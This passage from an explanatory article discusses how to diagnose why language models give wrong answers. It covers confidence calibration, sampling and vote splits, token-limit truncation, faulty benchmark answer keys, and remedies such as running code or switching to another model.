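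On questions that the models got wrong at every level, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When all the answers are wrong, ECE is the average stated confidence, so both models stated more confidence in their wrong answers. Mei and colleagues don't report whether confidence in right answers rose by as much. If it did, a user could still use stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones equally well.

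A model can easily become better calibrated on average while also becoming more confident in its mistakes. Suppose a model gives 85% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. With more thinking, it gives 92% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Its overconfidence falls from 25 points to 12, but its confidence in its remaining errors rises from 85% to 92%. Something similar happens with agreement when thinking corrects many errors but leaves the rest more concentrated on one answer.

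Two papers that report growing overconfidence are weaker evidence than their titles suggest. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident climate experts were in various statements. Raising its thinking budget from 0 to 384 tokens increased its average overestimate from 6% to 21.3%. This test measures how well the model predicts experts' confidence, not how well it judges its own answers.

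*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* prompted Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, for four amounts of reasoning on 47 trick questions. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.044 with no reasoning to 0.104 with a little, then fell to 0.015 with the most. These figures can't be right if they describe the same answers as the paper's other results. ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, which the paper gives as 0.49 with no reasoning and about 0.25 with the most. The narrower gap suggests that more reasoning reduced overconfidence, although only 42% of responses were usable.

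Stated confidence may also reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence level. The models then chose, in a step they had not known about, whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four reasoning models and four benchmarks, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 cases. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16.

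Even well-calibrated confidence could predict whether a model submits an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in half its answers and 60% in the other half, is right at exactly those rates, and submits only the first half. Its confidence then predicts submission with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.7.

To address this problem, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence explained by answer-token probability. In non-reasoning models, the rest still predicted the choice but predicted correctness no better than chance. This is fairly good evidence that stated confidence partly reflects how likely a model is to keep its answer, largely regardless of whether the answer is right. The test is less conclusive for reasoning models, because answer-token probability captures so little of their uncertainty. The difference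 between predicting the choice and predicting correctness was about as large in reasoning models as in the others, so reasoning doesn't seem to remove this part of stated confidence.

### Reading unanimous, split and scattered answers

Getting the same answer in all eight samples shows that the model gives it reliably, but eight samples give only a rough estimate of how often. A model that gives other answers 31% of the time will still give the same answer in all eight samples about 5% of the time. More samples improve the estimate, but they can't show whether the answer is right.

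To estimate how often unanimous answers are wrong, a user can test the same model, with the same thinking setting and number of samples, on similar questions with known answers. If the model is unanimous on 120 test questions and wrong on 12 of them, the estimated error rate for unanimous answers is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 17%. This estimate shouldn't be applied to a different model or to much harder questions. For an important answer, shuffling the options or asking a different model is more informative than drawing another eight samples from the same model.

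A split vote, such as five to three, means the model often reaches at least two different answers. The larger group is usually the better choice, but both can be wrong. The same split is stronger evidence for the larger group's answer on open-ended questions, where two unrelated mistakes rarely give the same number. On a four-option question, random guessing would produce at least five matching answers out of eight about 11% of the time.

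Scattered answers are a good reason to distrust any single one of them, unless the differences come from formatting or cut-off replies. The most common answer can still be worth checking. If three of eight answers to an open-ended problem match and the other five all differ, the agreement score is only 38%, but the three probably share a line of reasoning, which could be the correct solution or a common mistake.

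## How can one tell what kind of failure a wrong answer is?

One wrong answer gives little evidence about its cause. Asking the same question again shows whether the model repeats the mistake, and changing one thing about the question shows what the mistake depends on. A sensible order is to sample the question several times, set aside replies that never finished, sort the rest by accuracy and error concentration, check the answer key, and then vary the question, the method or the model. The early steps take little effort and can remove many apparent errors that don't come from the model's reasoning. The evidence for these steps comes from different studies, several of which used models that don't think before answering.

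### Sample again and set aside unfinished replies

One way to tell is to ask the question at least eight times, with the settings that produced the wrong answer, and group the answers by value or meaning. It also helps to save each reply's finish reason, a label that shows whether the model stopped by itself or hit the token limit. A model that hit the limit ran out of room, which is different from reaching a wrong conclusion.

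An unfinished reply can be mistaken for a wrong answer if the grading software picks up a number from the middle of the calculation. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) gives examples from a test of three reasoning models on 15 competition problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. On one problem, two models ran out of tokens one step before the answer. On another, QwQ-32B appeared to answer 16,777,192. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens let it finish and revealed a different failure, in which it answered 34 even though its own check had just shown that 34 was wrong (the correct answer was 797).

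Rathva attributes 8 of 11 errors to the token limit and 2 to an invalid deduction that models shared. The 11 errors are probably problems rather than replies, since 34 of the 45 replies were wrong. Rathva also reports that 11 of the 12 replies that finished were right. That leaves only one finished wrong reply, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all three models reached the same wrong answer to one problem through a shared deduction. Some of those replies may have hit the limit too. The limit was also very low compared with the roughly 16,000 tokens per AIME problem that Qwen3-8B used with thinking on in Althoubi's experiment. The study shows why the finish reason matters, but not how often truncation causes errors at ordinary limits.

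*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) has a larger sample, though with thinking off. Yang and Hou gave 150 mathematics problems to three Qwen models with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The automatic grader did not mark 77 of the 450 replies correct, and 49 of those had hit the limit without giving a final answer. Only five of 300 replies from two DeepSeek models hit the limit in this way. When Yang and Hou raised it to 8,192 tokens, all five finished, three with a correct answer and two with a wrong one. Rerunning an unfinished reply with a higher limit is therefore the natural way to find out whether it is a failure and, if so, what kind.

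A model that repeatedly hits a generous output limit has a problem other than the size of the limit. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems. On one of them, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit when it could search the web, but solved the problem without web access.

### Compare accuracy with error concentration

The finished replies show how often the model is right and how far its errors agree. Li and colleagues combine the two into four failure states. A question is "wrong" if no sample is correct and "flawed" if some are. It is "stably" so if the errors fall on one answer and "dispersed" if they spread over several. Here is an invented example of each, with ten samples:

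| State | Correct samples | Split of the wrong answers | Collision index | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stably wrong | 0 | 9/1 | 0.80 | Wrong |
| Dispersed wrong | 0 | 3/2/2/1/1/1 | 0.11 | Wrong |
| Stably flawed | 4 | 6 | 1 | Wrong |
| Dispersed flawed | 4 | 2/1/1/1/1 | 0.07 | Right |

Li and colleagues interpret a wrong answer as a firm false belief if the model gives it consistently, and as confusion if the model's wrong answers are dispersed. In the first case, the stably flawed state, one strong wrong answer competes with the correct one. In the second, the dispersed flawed state, the wrong answers are weak and the correct answer is easier to find.

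Althoubi links a high collision index to the stably wrong state, but the stably flawed example has an even higher index, so one also needs the accuracy to diagnose the failure.

Whether a failure counts as "wrong" or "flawed" depends on the number of samples. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 35% chance of giving no correct answer in ten samples, but only a 1.5% chance in forty. Li and colleagues also don't set a cut-off between stable and dispersed errors, so it is better to report the counts along with the label.

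Results from Ma and Zhang suggest that even reasoning models' errors are often spread across different answers. On 150 competition mathematics questions, they followed each 16-response vote with eight more responses from the same model. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses repeated its answer in 31% of cases, and all eight did in only 8%. In 60% of cases, no answer appeared five or more times among the new responses.

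Researchers should record each answer, not just whether it is right. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing, has two sets of documents for each question, meant to separate random guessing from "consistent false belief". Depending on the model, an error on the first set made an error on the second 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely. But differences in difficulty between questions could produce such ratios without any false belief. Suppose a model fails at random, 1% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. An error on the first set then makes an error on the second about seven times as likely, because the question is probably one of the hard ones.

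### Check the answer key

An answer that a model gives consistently may be marked wrong because the benchmark's answer key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, and a strong model gives the true answer to those every time. Suppose the model makes real errors on another 6%, and on a third of those it gives the same wrong answer every time. The faulty key then accounts for a third of all apparent errors, but 60% of the unanimous ones. This 60% share grows as the model improves.

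Chandra and colleagues initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Astra answered each problem only once in each setting, so it is unclear how consistently it would have given those answers.

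A much larger audit had similar results. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 250 questions from four benchmarks on which automatic graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. The reviewers blamed the question or its answer key in 143 cases, the grader in 95, and the model in 12. On two of the benchmarks, the model had up to five attempts, and the audit covered only the questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt. The reviewers still blamed the model for only 11 of these 154 failures.

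These labels have some weaknesses. The reviewers blamed the benchmark whenever a question or its key was defective, whatever the model had answered, so the model wasn't necessarily right in all 143 cases. Each review included a preliminary assessment written by AI, which could have influenced the verdict. Two reviewers checked 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. But only 22 of the disagreements were about whether to blame the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, it would be at fault in at most 34 out of 250 cases.

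Some faults in the answer key or the grading are easy to spot. One question asked for the value of $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$, and its key gave $-\sqrt{2}$. Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, so the key had to be wrong. In another case, the grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the same value written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

Harder cases need an expert, preferably one who works on the problem before seeing either answer. For two other benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. Language models can help with grading but are less suitable for these harder cases. Yang and Hou had three models judge 164 answers that the automatic grader may have wrongly rejected, and all three accepted 118 of them. The models saw the reference answer, so they could recognize the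 same answer written differently, but they might not notice if the reference itself was wrong.

Since faulty keys produce stable errors, it makes sense to spend an expert's time on the stably wrong questions first.

### Find the mistake that the attempts share

If the answer key is right, the next step is to read several reasoning chains for the same question and look for the point where they all go wrong. After correcting or removing faulty questions, Ansari and colleagues did this for 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got right in at most one of four attempts. The mistakes they describe are mostly about what the question asks or allows, and much of the physics in those attempts was correct.

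One question was to find the sum of three symmetry factors. All four attempts had the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead. Another question was about a projectile that explodes in flight. All four attempts applied a centre-of-mass rule to the fragments' landing points, although the fragments could land at different times. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports similar mistakes in stronger models, which sometimes give a familiar textbook result or a different quantity from the one requested.

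A shared mistake suggests what to change in the problem. For the projectile, one could add a sentence saying that the fragments land at different times. If the error disappears, the model had probably overlooked that possibility. If it remains, the model may not understand why the timing matters. Ansari and colleagues didn't run such tests.

### Change one thing at a time

One should compare the results of each change with fresh samples on the original question, because a close vote can flip by chance. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time. In a new set of eight samples, the correct answer will win outright about 17% of the time, even if the change had no effect. One should also try the change on questions that the model gets right, since a change that corrects some votes may make others wrong.

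The simplest change to a multiple-choice question is to reorder its options, which can reveal a model's preference for certain positions, as in Ding's shuffling test.

**Rewording the question** is a weaker test. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), four models were mostly stable when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. A wrong answer that persists after rewording could therefore come from almost any kind of repeated mistake. It is more informative if the wrong answer disappears, because that suggests the model had misread a phrase.

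Comparing **solution formats** can expose errors that depend on how a model works out its answer. In *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small image-reading models to solve geometry problems in four formats: Python code or a program in a special geometry language, each with or without an explanation in words. When two formats both failed, their wrong answers matched in 34% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. All four formats produced the same wrong answer on only 2.5% to 4.9% of the test problems.

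The two results have different denominators, because the second includes problems that the models solved. The models' usual answers were wrong on 29% to 49% of the problems, so very roughly one failure in ten is an error shared by all four formats. The study also doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the format, because it doesn't compare samples in the same format, which might differ nearly as often. Some errors will survive any change of format. For example, a model that reads an angle of 101° as 104° will use the wrong number in all four.

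**Running code** changes the method more substantially. Ma and Zhang compared several sources of eight new answers, and replaced the original vote when at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer:

| Source of the new answers | Wrong votes replaced | Wrong votes confirmed | Net change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, more reasoning | 4.5% | 30.8% | +0.7 |
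| Same model, programs that a computer ran | 19.9% | 10.6% | +2.2 |
| A more accurate model | 41.1% | 16.5% | +8.6 |
| A less accurate model | 13.7% | 21.7% | −1.2 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed a wrong vote. The programs replaced about four times as many wrong votes, though not always with the correct answer. When Ma and Zhang required six matching answers instead of five, the programs corrected 2.59 votes per 100 questions and introduced no new errors. About 22 votes per 100 were wrong, so the programs corrected only about 12% of them.

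The programs also confirmed the wrong answer much less often, partly because many of them failed to produce a usable answer. Among the wrong votes with at least five usable answers, the programs still confirmed the error less often, in about 15% of cases compared with 32% for more reasoning. So using a different method seems to avoid some repeated mistakes.

The improvement may depend on actually running the programs. In a smaller test with gpt-oss-20b, running them led to 15 replacements across five questions and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. When the model only predicted the same programs' output, there were no replacements.

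### Try a different model

Testing a second model on the same question can show whether a mistake is specific to the first. If a similar model gets the question right, the first probably has a gap or misconception. If both give the same wrong answer, the question may contain a trap, or the answer key may be wrong.

Different models often fail on the same questions. In *EpiLens* (2026), two Gemini models classified 122 epidemiology papers five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the geographical label wrong at least once for 12 papers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 23. Eleven papers were on both lists, compared with about two expected if the errors were unrelated. This shows that the same papers were difficult for both models, but the models may have chosen different wrong labels.

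Some stable errors also recur across models. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that refine a whole answer in several passes instead of writing it token by token. Their answers were wrong but highly consistent in 78 cases, about 13% of all incorrect cases. Twelve questions led to such errors in at least two models. In Rathva's study, all three models answered 196 to a problem whose correct answer was 756. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between two models' self-consistent errors, so how often models share a wrong answer probably depends heavily on the questions and the models.

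The second model should solve the question without seeing the first model's answer. When Rathva asked QwQ-32B to check a DeepSeek model's wrong answer of 196, QwQ-32B accepted it, having made the same mistake itself. Across 90 such checks, the models never recovered a correct answer, and on one problem all three rejected a correct answer. The low token limit may have contributed to these results.

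In practice, switching to a stronger model may be enough. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, using a more accurate model as a helper corrected many of the weaker model's votes, but the combination wasn't clearly better than the more accurate model alone.

### Match the remedy to the failure

Drawing more samples and taking a vote corrects scattered errors, as long as the correct answer is the most common one. Correcting a repeated error requires new information or a different method, as does correcting scattered errors when the correct answer rarely appears.

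| Finding | Probable cause | Remedy to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies hit the token limit | Too little room to finish | A higher limit |
| Errors scatter and the correct answer leads | Random slips | More samples and a vote |
| Errors scatter and the correct answer rarely appears | Missing knowledge or no workable method | Reference material, tools or a stronger model |
| The error follows an option's position | Preference for a letter | A new option order for each sample |
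| The error disappears after a clarification | Misread question | Clearer wording |
| The error disappears when a computer runs the model's code | Faulty calculation or incomplete search | Code for similar questions |
| The error survives every change, but another model avoids it | Misconception specific to the model | The other model, or the missing information |
| Several models repeat the error | Shared misconception or faulty key | An expert's independent solution |

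A change that corrects a wrong answer suggests what caused the error but doesn't prove it. Using code might fix an answer because it makes the model restate the problem, and a clarification might give away part of the solution. The diagnosis is much more likely to be right if the same change also fixes similar errors on other questions.
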